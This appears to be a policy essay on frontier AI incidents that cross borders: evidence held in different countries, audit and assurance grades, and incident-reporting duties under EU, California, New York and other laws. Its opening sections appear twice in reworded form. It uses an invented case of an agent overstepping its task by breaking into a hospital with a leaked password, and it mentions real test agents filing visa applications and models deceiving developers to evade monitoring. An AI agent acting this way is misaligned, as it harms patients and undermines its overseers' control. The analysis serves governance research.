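# Frontier AI incidents across borders and the limits of transparency and independent audit

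## What a frontier AI incident is, and what audits and assurance mean

A frontier AI incident is an event in which one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day causes serious harm or acts outside its authorised limits. The company that built the system usually holds most of the evidence. The people harmed, and the authorities responsible for their safety, may be in another country and have no power over that company. They can learn more if the company discloses more, or if someone independent checks what it does not disclose. The vocabulary for both is still settling. Perset and Aranda (2024) still called "AI incident" an emerging term in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, which set out definitions for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

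### An invented case

Suppose a company in country A trains an AI model and builds an agent on it, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task without a person approving each step. The company runs the agent on rented servers in country B and gives it the routine job of collecting published figures on drug doses. The agent finds the login page of a hospital in country C, tries a password leaked years before, and gets in. It copies some patient files and overloads the database that schedules operations, so the hospital cancels a day of surgery.

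Five kinds of record bear on what happened, and no single authority can demand all of them.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What an investigator could learn from it | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records: data, feedback, methods, log of changes to the model | Developer, in A | Whether something in the training made a break-in likely | Courts and regulators of A |
| Run logs: instructions, web pages the agent read, commands, outputs | Developer, perhaps with copies on the servers in B | What task the agent had, what it read and did, in what order | A, by an order to the company; B may reach copies on its soil |
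| Chain of thought: the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers | Developer, usually with the run logs | What plan the model wrote down before it tried the password | As for the run logs |
| Server logs: connections, times, customer accounts | Hosting company, in B | That traffic went from this customer's machines to the hospital, and when | Courts and regulators of B |
| The hospital's own logs | Hospital, in C | Which account opened, which files left, what stopped working | Courts and regulators of C |

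The last column follows the ordinary rule that a state may enforce its law only on its own territory. Investigators from C may not search a server in B or an office in A unless that state consents or international law specifically authorizes it. They normally request mutual legal assistance and wait for a reply. Cami and Karsai, in *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction and Electronic Evidence*, describe the same problem in criminal cases generally, where evidence originates in one state, is stored in a second and is controlled by a provider in a third.

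Delay can destroy evidence, because companies delete logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies store nothing unless the law requires it. A request that has to pass through two governments can easily take more than 30 days, so the logs may be gone before it arrives.

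The hospital can reconstruct the damage from its own logs, but not the cause. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (how the developer trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the material the agent encountered) and cognitive errors (visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly). They use the term "cognitive errors" without claiming that the agent has a human-like mind. In the hospital case, the training might have rewarded finished tasks regardless of method, a web page might have carried a planted instruction, or the agent might have treated the hospital's site as part of its assignment. Each of these causes needs a different fix, but the hospital sees the same login in all three cases.

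Ezell and colleagues also identify which records are relevant to which causes. Training documentation is relevant only to system factors, and prompts and web pages only to context, while the chain of thought and the log of the model's actions are relevant to all the causes they list. The hospital therefore lacks one of the most informative records, the chain of thought. Public incident databases usually lack it too, since they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Investigators who do have it should still be careful, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

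The developer may also be unaware of some harms, such as a hospital cancelling surgery. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single actor can see every sign of harm, and that some harms come to light only because the people affected report them. It cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) similarly notes that the log of the company running an agent may be better for learning how a tool changed the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's log may be better for learning the tool's own effects.

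### Incident, near miss, developer, affected party

A developer is the company that trains the AI system and holds its records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also counts companies that significantly extend someone else's model, but not companies that only use one. It defines the frontier as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. If a separate firm had bought access to the model and run the agent, that firm might have held some of the run logs, and the table would need another row. An affected party is any person, organisation or government whose systems or interests the incident touched. This includes the hospital and its patients and, less obviously, the hosting company in B.

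If a monitor at the developer instead cuts the agent's connection after it logs in but before it opens a file, surgery goes ahead. This is a near miss, because harm was possible but did not follow. The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires actual harm, whether to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard", and Perset and Aranda put near misses in that category. The definitions of a computer-security incident collected by NIST, the US standards institute, are wider, and a violation of law or security policy is enough. Computer-security specialists using those definitions would therefore call the interrupted login an incident, while people using the OECD's would call it only a hazard.

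The wider sense of "incident" fits AI agents better. An agent that broke its limits once without causing damage can break them again and cause damage, so whether an event deserves attention shouldn't depend on luck. In the wider sense, the interrupted login is both an incident and a near miss. Counting incidents is harder than deciding what qualifies as one. Sidhu and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the same agent entering forty hospitals in one night counts as one incident or forty.

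The choice of definition matters most for near misses because often only the developer knows that one occurred. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that many near misses should stay below the threshold for formal reports to government and be shared voluntarily instead. This reasoning is sensible up to a point, since too many trivial reports would bury the serious ones, and companies will share less if sharing exposes them to a legal duty. But the sharing scheme it describes has so far run among the Forum's own member companies. The hospital in C is outside that scheme, so it would hear of the interrupted login only if its own staff noticed or the developer told it.

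### Disclosure and checking

Suppose the developer publishes sixty pages on the hospital case, with log extracts and a timeline. This is transparency, the disclosure of information by the party that holds it. Readers learn a lot about the incident but cannot tell whether the extracts leave out a second break-in. Now suppose the developer publishes nothing but lets an outside team read its logs under a confidentiality agreement, and the team reports in one paragraph that the agent entered one hospital's network and no other outside network. This is assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim, given by someone who has checked it. Readers learn almost nothing else about the incident, but they have some reason to believe that the agent entered no other outside network, which is what other hospitals most want to know.

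The strength of that reason depends on the team and on the files it received. If the developer withheld some logs, the team may believe what it wrote in the paragraph and still be wrong. The paragraph's reliability therefore depends on completeness, meaning that the records an examiner receives include everything relevant.

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in frontier developers. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep many relevant details confidential, interpreting those details takes expertise, and outsiders are right to be sceptical of firms that assess themselves. Several of these writers work at organisations that already assess AI models from outside, so they have a stake in this conclusion, but I think the argument holds regardless of who makes it.

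## What a frontier AI incident is, and what audits and assurance mean

A frontier AI incident is an event in which one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day causes serious harm or acts outside its authorised limits. The company that built the system usually holds most of the evidence about it. The people harmed, and the authorities responsible for their safety, may be in another country and have no power over that company. They can learn more if the company discloses more, or if an independent party inspects what it does not disclose. The vocabulary for both is still settling. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) set out definitions for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, but still called "AI incident" an emerging term.

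### An invented case

Suppose a company in country A trains an AI model and builds an agent on it, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task without a person approving each step. The company runs the agent on rented servers in country B and gives it the routine job of collecting published figures on drug doses. The agent finds the login page of a hospital in country C, tries a password that someone leaked years before, and gets in. It copies some patient files and overloads the database that schedules operations, so the hospital cancels a day of surgery.

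Five kinds of record bear on what happened, and no single authority can demand all of them.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What an investigator could learn from it | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records: data, feedback, methods, log of changes to the model | Developer, in A | Whether something in the training made a break-in likely | Courts and regulators of A |
| Run logs: instructions, web pages the agent read, commands, outputs | Developer, perhaps with copies on the servers in B | What task the agent had, what it read and did, in what order | A, by an order to the company; B may reach copies on its soil |
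| Chain of thought: the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers | Developer, usually with the run logs | What plan the model wrote down before it tried the password | As for the run logs |
| Server logs: connections, times, customer accounts | Hosting company, in B | That traffic went from this customer's machines to the hospital, and when | Courts and regulators of B |
| The hospital's own logs | Hospital, in C | Which account opened, which files left, what stopped working | Courts and regulators of C |

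The last column follows the ordinary rule that a state may enforce its law only on its own territory. Investigators from C may not search a server in B or an office in A unless that state consents or international law gives them specific authority. Normally they send a request for mutual legal assistance and wait. *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction and Electronic Evidence*, by Cami and Karsai, describes evidence being scattered in the same way in criminal cases generally, where it originates in one state, is stored in a second and is controlled by a provider in a third.

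Investigators can lose evidence by waiting, because logs expire. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies store nothing unless the law requires it. A request that has to pass through two governments can easily take longer than 30 days.

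The hospital can use its own logs to reconstruct the damage but not the cause. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (how the developer trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the material the agent encountered) and cognitive errors, their term for visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. They don't claim that the agent has a human-like mind. In the hospital case, the training might have rewarded finished tasks regardless of method, a web page might have contained a planted instruction, or the agent might have treated the hospital's site as part of its assignment. Each cause would need a different fix, but the hospital would see the same login in all three cases.

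Ezell and colleagues also match records to causes. In their scheme, training documentation is relevant only to system factors, and prompts and web pages only to context, while the chain of thought and the log of the model's actions are relevant to every kind of cause. The chain of thought is therefore one of the most informative records, but the hospital has no part of it. Public incident databases usually lack it too, since they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Even an investigator who has the chain of thought should be careful, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

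The developer may also miss some harms, such as a hospital cancelling surgery. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that no single actor can see every sign of harm, and that some harms come to light only because the people affected report them. They cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Similarly, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that the log of the company running an agent may be better for learning how a tool changed the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's log may be better for learning what the tool itself did.

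### Incident, near miss, developer, affected party

A developer is the company that trains the AI system and holds its records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also count companies that significantly extend someone else's model, but not those that only use one. They define frontier systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. If a separate firm had bought access to the model and run the agent, that firm might have held some of the run logs, and the table would need another row. An affected party is any person, organisation or government whose systems or interests the incident touched. This clearly includes the hospital and its patients and, less obviously, the hosting company in B.

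Suppose instead that the agent logs in, but a monitor at the developer cuts the connection before it opens a file, and surgery goes ahead. This is a near miss, because harm was possible but did not follow. Under the OECD's definitions, an AI incident requires actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", and Perset and Aranda put near misses in that category. The definitions of a computer-security incident collected by NIST, the US standards institute, are wider, and a violation of law or security policy is enough. The interrupted login is therefore only a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident under those NIST collects.

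The wider sense fits AI agents better. An agent that broke its limits once without damage can break them again with damage, and whether an event deserves attention shouldn't depend on luck. In this sense, the interrupted login is both an incident and a near miss. Counting incidents is harder than identifying them. If the same agent enters forty hospitals in one night, that could be one incident or forty, and Sidhu and colleagues list the question as open.

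The choice of definition matters most for near misses because often only the developer knows that one occurred. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that some near misses will fall below the threshold for formal reports to government and are better suited to voluntary sharing. This is sensible as far as it goes, because too many trivial reports would make the serious ones hard to find, and companies will share less if sharing exposes them to a legal duty. But the Forum's sharing scheme has so far run among its own member companies, so the hospital in C would hear of the interrupted login only if its own staff noticed or the developer chose to tell it.

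### Disclosure and checking

Transparency is the disclosure of information by the party that holds it. If the developer published sixty pages on the hospital case, with log extracts and a timeline, readers would know far more than before but still couldn't tell whether the extracts left out a second break-in. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, given by someone who has checked it. Even if the developer published nothing, an outside team could provide assurance by reading its logs under a confidentiality agreement and reporting only that the agent entered one hospital and no other outside network. Readers would learn almost nothing else about the event, but they would have some reason to believe the finding, and other hospitals most want to know whether the agent broke in anywhere else.

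The strength of that reason depends on the team and the files it received. If the developer held back some logs, the team may have written the paragraph in good faith and still be wrong. The paragraph's accuracy therefore depends partly on completeness, which means that the records an examiner receives include everything relevant.

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in frontier developers. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential, interpreting those details takes expertise, and outsiders are right to be sceptical of firms that assess themselves. Several of these writers work at organisations that already assess AI models from outside, so they have an interest in the recommendation, but their argument can be judged without relying on their word. They slightly understate the value of publication.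 The hospital can compare a published timeline with its own logs and catch a false entry, which it cannot do with an auditor's one-paragraph opinion.

Audits differ from evaluations and investigations. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. An audit checks whether a developer's claims are true, or whether its practices meet a stated standard, and the auditor must be independent of the developer. An investigation follows an incident and examines what happened and why. In the hospital case, an evaluator would show the model several hundred mock login pages and count how often it tries a leaked password. An auditor would check whether, throughout the year, the company's controls enforced its rule that agents may not log in to outside systems. An investigator would start from the cancelled operations and trace what caused them.

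Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. If the model tries the password in 2 of 500 mock trials, the behaviour is possible, but a planted instruction may still have caused the real break-in. An audit can be right about the company's public product even if the agent that entered the hospital was an internal build that no auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat one part, such as the public product, as if it stood for the whole company. They also use "evaluation" more loosely than the definition above, for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it. A claim that outsiders "evaluated" a system is therefore of little use until the reader knows which question they asked.

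### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long had to tell readers how much checking supports a conclusion. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. It bases its two grades of assurance on engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated.

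For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for instance that the developer's agents stayed within their network limits during the year. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and gives a negative conclusion, that nothing came to light in the procedures performed to suggest that the developer's statement is materially wrong. People who skim tend to mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance. Under the standard, limited assurance must still raise the reader's confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". ICAEW's *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from the accountancy institute for England and Wales, rules out absolute assurance because the risk never falls to zero.

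The definitions put no percentage on either grade, but a made-up example shows why the amount of work matters. Suppose the developer made 10,000 agent runs last year and 100 of them broke the network limits. An auditor who reads 60 runs picked at random has about a 55% chance of seeing none of the 100. With 300 runs, the chance drops to about 5%. Both figures assume that the auditor drew from all 10,000. If the developer handed over only the 9,900 compliant runs, no sample of them would reveal the other 100. The standard counts omissions as misstatements, so the auditor is supposed to consider this possibility, but finding the missing runs would require some other record, such as the hosting company's server logs.

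A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence for either grade may have to decline to give a conclusion, or resign. The standard does not cover some work that looks like assurance. If a security firm runs ten tests agreed with the developer and lists the results, accountants call the work agreed-upon procedures and do not count it as assurance. Brundage and colleagues have adapted the grades to frontier developers in four AI Assurance Levels, the lowest of which they also call limited assurance.

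### Proprietary and classified information

An auditor's conclusion stands in for records that the public cannot read, and there are two main grounds for withholding them. One is that they contain proprietary information, such as training methods or the code around a company's agents, which the company keeps secret for commercial reasons. The company can choose to disclose some or all of this information, usually under a contract. Examiners sign a nondisclosure agreement, perhaps read the files only on the company's premises, and may have to accept a redaction right, which lets the developer remove material from their published report. A court or regulator with authority over the company can often compel disclosure too, though commonly to itself and not to the public. Companies also withhold some information for reasons that have little to do with competitors. Brundage and colleagues note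 that developers already keep back details of how a model might assist a chemical or biological attack, since publishing them could help an attacker. In practice the company controls access to those details in the same way.

Classified information is information that a state restricts by law to people with security clearance. The company cannot authorize access to it. The state that classified it has to release it or clear the reader, and a clearance from C gives access to A's files only if A agrees.

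The same document can be both a trade secret and classified. Suppose A's defence ministry tested how well the developer's model could break into networks, and company engineers and ministry staff wrote up the results together. The report would contain the company's trade secrets and the ministry's knowledge of which attacks work. The company could refuse to publish it even if the ministry declassified it, and while it remained classified, company staff would not be allowed to share it even if the company were willing. The hospital in C, which has an interest in knowing how well the model can break into networks, would have to persuade both and could not legally compel either. Brundage and colleagues expect that audits at their highest level would probably need government involvement, for this reason among others, and might need auditors with security clearances and representatives of more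 than one jurisdiction.

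## What reporting and audit laws require, and where reports may go

The hospital in C cannot make the developer explain itself, but a government with authority over the developer can order it to report. The EU, California and New York have each passed a law that requires reporting for the most capable models. The EU's duty is in its AI Act of 2024, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details for companies that sign it. California's is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's is in the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives the act's final wording, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives the reporting duty as it appears in the state's business law.

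### What a developer must report

The EU reporting duty applies only when an incident has caused harm, so it does not cover near misses. Sidhu and colleagues quote the Act's definition of a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

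California's term is "critical safety incident", and SB 53 lists four kinds:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its outputs), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury follows.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk.

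Only the deception case can be reportable before anyone is harmed, and deception is not reportable if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

California sets a high threshold for "catastrophic risk", defining it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York copied California's definitions. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied reports to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

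*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats the EU's two reporting duties separately. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, roughly those in sensitive uses that the Act lists. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶, so an incident involving a model between the two thresholds can be reportable in the EU but not in California.

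| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, same definition |
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
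| To whom | National authorities; since a 2026 amendment, the European AI Office for some providers | European AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | "Without undue delay"; a staged schedule for signatories of the Code | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
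| Content | Report on the serious incident | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement, whether internal use was involved | Same four items |
| Penalty | Administrative fines | Administrative fines | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
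| Internal testing | Generally exempt before market release, except tests in real-world conditions | Same general exemption | Covered | Covered |

The American penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A "large" developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, so California's maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clauses in both states do not cover them.

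The deadlines also start at different moments. In California the 15 days run from the developer's discovery of the incident, so a company that is still unsure whether anyone was injured can argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, which leaves less room to wait. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, singles out the 72 hours as a marked departure from California. Article 55 sets no number of days. Schwab and colleagues object that a company cannot clearly breach a duty that has no stated period, although the Code's schedule partly solves this for companies that signed it.

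An agent can do damage during internal testing, before its developer sells it to anyone. Neither American law requires a model to be on the market for an incident to count, and their forms have an entry for internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU position is less clear. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that leaves a laboratory test and enters a real hospital's systems doesn't fit either category well.

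### One intrusion, several deadlines

This example sets the hospital case in March 2027, when the New York duty will be in force. At 9:00 on Monday 1 March, the developer's staff learn of the break-in and the cancelled surgery. Nobody has been hurt so far.

This is probably not a critical safety incident in California or New York. The agent did not touch any model's weights, and nobody has died or been injured. If it did not deceive its developer, only the catastrophic-risk clause could apply. A state lawyer might argue that an unsupervised agent in hospital systems could have killed more than 50 people. The developer would answer that the risk that materialized was the loss of some files and a day's operations, which is far below the threshold.

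The result changes if a patient dies because the hospital postponed an operation.

| Regime | Nobody hurt | A patient dies, and the developer learns of it at the same moment | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably no duty | By 16 March | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Probably no duty | By 9:00 on Thursday 4 March | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
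| EU, Article 55, if C is a member state | Without undue delay, if copying the files infringed fundamental-rights obligations | Without undue delay | European AI Office |
| EU, Article 73, if C is a member state and the agent is high-risk | By 16 March, on the same condition | By 11 March | C's authorities, or the AI Office for some providers |
| India, if C is India | Within six hours if the event counts as AI-assisted exploitation; the duty falls on parties other than the developer | Same | CERT-In, the national computer-emergency team |

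The developer could still dispute the American entries for a death on two grounds. Neither state defines "loss of control", so the developer could say that it kept control because it could have shut the agent down at any time. It could also say that the patient's illness, not the agent, caused the death. In the EU, Article 73 may not apply, since an agent that collects published figures on drug doses is probably not a high-risk system.

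The 24-hour deadline is also narrow. It applies only when an event that already counts as a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the scheduling database is still down and patients are in danger but nobody has been hurt, the loss-of-control clause does not apply, and neither does the 24-hour deadline. In most cases, the 24 hours would start only after someone had been hurt or killed.

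Once it applies, though, the wording is unusually open. The developer must tell "an authority" appropriate to the incident, including any police or public-safety agency with jurisdiction, which could include the police in C. But the law doesn't name a foreign authority, and a developer could reasonably claim to have complied by calling an agency at home.

If the developer's monitor had cut the connection before the agent opened a file, none of the binding duties in the table would normally require the developer to report. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the instruments they examined. The EU's Code defines near misses, but a provider has to act on one only if it judges that the near miss has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. Korean guidance for financial companies goes further by asking them to report to the supervisor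 if they are merely concerned that a serious AI incident may occur, but it is voluntary and covers one industry.

China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents require operators of networks in China to report them. If C were China, the duty to report might therefore fall on the hospital rather than the foreign developer.

### The White House statement

In October 2026 the White House made a broader demand after Anthropic disclosed that its test agents had, among other things, submitted visa applications on a State Department website. The government's Super Intelligence Force declared that notification and repair of harm were "not optional". According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report, the statement told AI companies to report every security breach immediately, work with the institutions harmed and cooperate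 with federal and state law enforcement. It called this a critical national-security duty and warned that the administration would not tolerate late reports.

On its face, the demand is much wider than SB 53. It has no threshold of death or injury, and the developer's duty to notify extends to the institutions harmed, whereas under SB 53 the report goes to a state office. The agent's entry into the hospital would count as a breach even if nobody were hurt. It is less clear whether the developer would have to notify a hospital in another country, because the published accounts mention only American authorities.

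The statement appears to have little legal force. It did not specify penalties, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report, mentions no way to monitor compliance. The Force is a group of officials President Trump put in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) describes its task as reviewing how agencies learn of AI breaches and other failures, then recommending improvements, including under existing government powers. The group's statement is not a statute or regulation, so a company that ignored it would break the law only if another law already required it to report.

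MeriTalk (2026) reports that on 17 October Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Force, cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. The Force has 120 days from 4 October, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations.

Companies still have reason to take the statement seriously. The Force's other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate the companies, and the chief technology officer of the Pentagon, which buys their products. A company can comply to protect those relationships, even without a legal duty. But outsiders can't easily assess this kind of pressure. The administration also had a separate framework for overseeing advanced models, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House planned to keep it secret. The outlet's sources said that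 the framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by models before release, and that even the companies involved were largely working from memory.

Federal action could change where state reports go. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for SB 53's reporting rules if its standards are equivalent or stricter. A developer following the federal standard might then never report to California. New York allows the same substitution but requires developers to send it a copy of every report at the same time as they send the report to federal authorities. The October statement would be a poor candidate for either state because, although it calls for fast reporting, the accounts of it give no definition of a critical incident to compare with the states' definition.

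### Why a report stays where the developer filed it

If the patient dies and the developer files a report in California, people in C still have no right to read it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and New York's law does the same. The California Legislature's reason was that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is fair while a vulnerability remains unfixed, but the exemption has no end date, so it continues after the fix.

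Officials may pass the report on, but they don't have to. In California, the emergency office or the attorney general may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments or the hospital. Before sending a report, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Under Section 1422, New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase that does not clearly include or exclude foreign ones. It may consider the same risks but doesn't have to. Reports remain exempt from New York's public-records law when the office sends them to another government body.

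Neither law requires the developer to notify the affected party. The hospital could file its own report, since both states must set up a reporting channel for the public and neither limits it to residents. However, the offices must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, so the hospital's report could go unread even if the developer reported the same event.

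Liability gives the developer a reason to write as little as possible, because a report must explain why the event qualifies. In the hospital case, the company would have to write that it lost control of its model and that someone died as a result, which the patient's family could use in court. The public-records exemption does not by itself keep the report out of a lawsuit, and SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place. New York's law gives private parties no new right to sue over violations, and it lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. These provisions reduce the developer's exposure but don't remove it, so a cautious lawyer could still advise the company that the event falls short of the definition.

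Legal privilege can let a company withhold the more informative documents. If the company's lawyers direct the internal investigation, their advice and much of their analysis may be privileged, in which case a court normally cannot order the company to hand them over. The underlying facts are not privileged, but anyone seeking them has to know what to ask for. American courts have mostly held that a company which voluntarily gives privileged material to one government agency loses the protection against other parties, which discourages companies from attaching their full investigation to a report. The state forms don't require the investigation anyway, only a date, a reason, a short statement and a yes or no about internal use.

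India has tried to reduce this fear. Schwab and colleagues describe a planned national database of AI incidents in which reports carry no threat of penalty, and a financial-sector committee's recommendation of a tolerant, good-faith approach to encourage early disclosure. This could bring in more candid reports, although a company loses nothing by staying silent.

Information can also get out through employees, but mostly to domestic recipients. Under SB 53, developers may not stop staff who work on critical safety risks from reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or punish them for doing so. That protection would not cover an engineer who sent the agent's logs to the hospital's regulator, even if the regulator needed them more than anyone in California did.

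### Military and national-security exclusions

The reporting laws cover less when a government is the customer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude risk from lawful federal government activity from catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A confidentiality term in a defence contract might therefore override the duty to report to California. Outsiders couldn't easily check whether a developer that hadn't reported was relying on such a term, because they may not be able to see the contract.

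The EU excludes systems that companies place on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a general-purpose model sold to both hospitals and armies does not qualify. Schwab and colleagues found a similar exclusion in South Korea's AI law for systems used solely for defence or national security. However, the South Korean government sets the exact boundary by presidential decree, so it can change the law's reach without asking parliament to amend it.

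These exclusions also limit what researchers can learn by reading laws. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their study because many of its rules are unpublished, so they could not tell whether a rule was missing or only unpublished. Their findings about missing duties therefore apply only to civilian AI.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

C could try to solve the problem with its own law. Schwab and colleagues examined how far jurisdictions like C had got with such laws. They chose 20 "middle powers", jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have markets or regulators of some importance. The 20 include Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the EU, which counts as one jurisdiction. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official legal texts and recorded each relevant provision separately, using AI models to help extract much of the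 material. They recorded a provision as absent when a completed search had found none and an outside expert on the jurisdiction had not pointed to another instrument.

Eight jurisdictions imposed no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany imposed none of their own, but EU law applies there directly. Across the sample, the researchers found 27 provisions that require or recommend incident reporting. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only three combine a deadline with a consequence. Two of those three are European, and the third requires Brazil's courts to report harmful events involving generative AI to another part of the state within 72 hours.

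The study's most important finding for the hospital is that no developer outside the EU was legally required to report serious AI incidents. The study did not cover the United States or China, so this does not contradict the California law. In most of the sample, a foreign developer could learn that its agent had shut down a local hospital and have no duty to file an AI-incident report with the local government. The UK's nearest equivalent was a non-binding evaluation template, and Brazil's was a bill that had not passed.

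"No duty" here means no duty under rules that deal with general-purpose AI or its particular risks, since the researchers counted only those. Ordinary laws on data breaches and network intrusions may still apply. In the hospital case, the theft of patient files might well trigger one of these laws, though the hospital could report only the damage and not the cause. Schwab and colleagues also note that even a serious AI failure may trigger no report under such laws if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and produces no suspicious transaction.

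No instrument in the study's sample creates a body to collect reports from different developers and compare them. The study is a working draft, and a few of its classifications may change, but this is one of its main conclusions and would probably hold after many such corrections. If agents built on three companies' models enter hospitals in three countries by the same method, each developer may report only its own part. The EU comes closest to a complete system, but it too receives reports from each provider separately. Someone would have to volunteer to put the cases together, and might lack the authority to obtain them.

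### Reports that do not fit together

Even if California sent its report to C, C could fail to match it with a report from Brussels about the same intrusion. California's form doesn't require the name of the victim, the country where the harm occurred or a copy of the logs. Those details might appear in the short statement, but a developer can omit them.

A standard form would help, and Sidhu and colleagues describe proposed templates that would record the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected and the surrounding context. They also discuss the common framework for AI incident reporting that the OECD published in 2025 as a global benchmark. It uses the OECD's harm-based definition of an incident, so countries could use it as a shared starting point.

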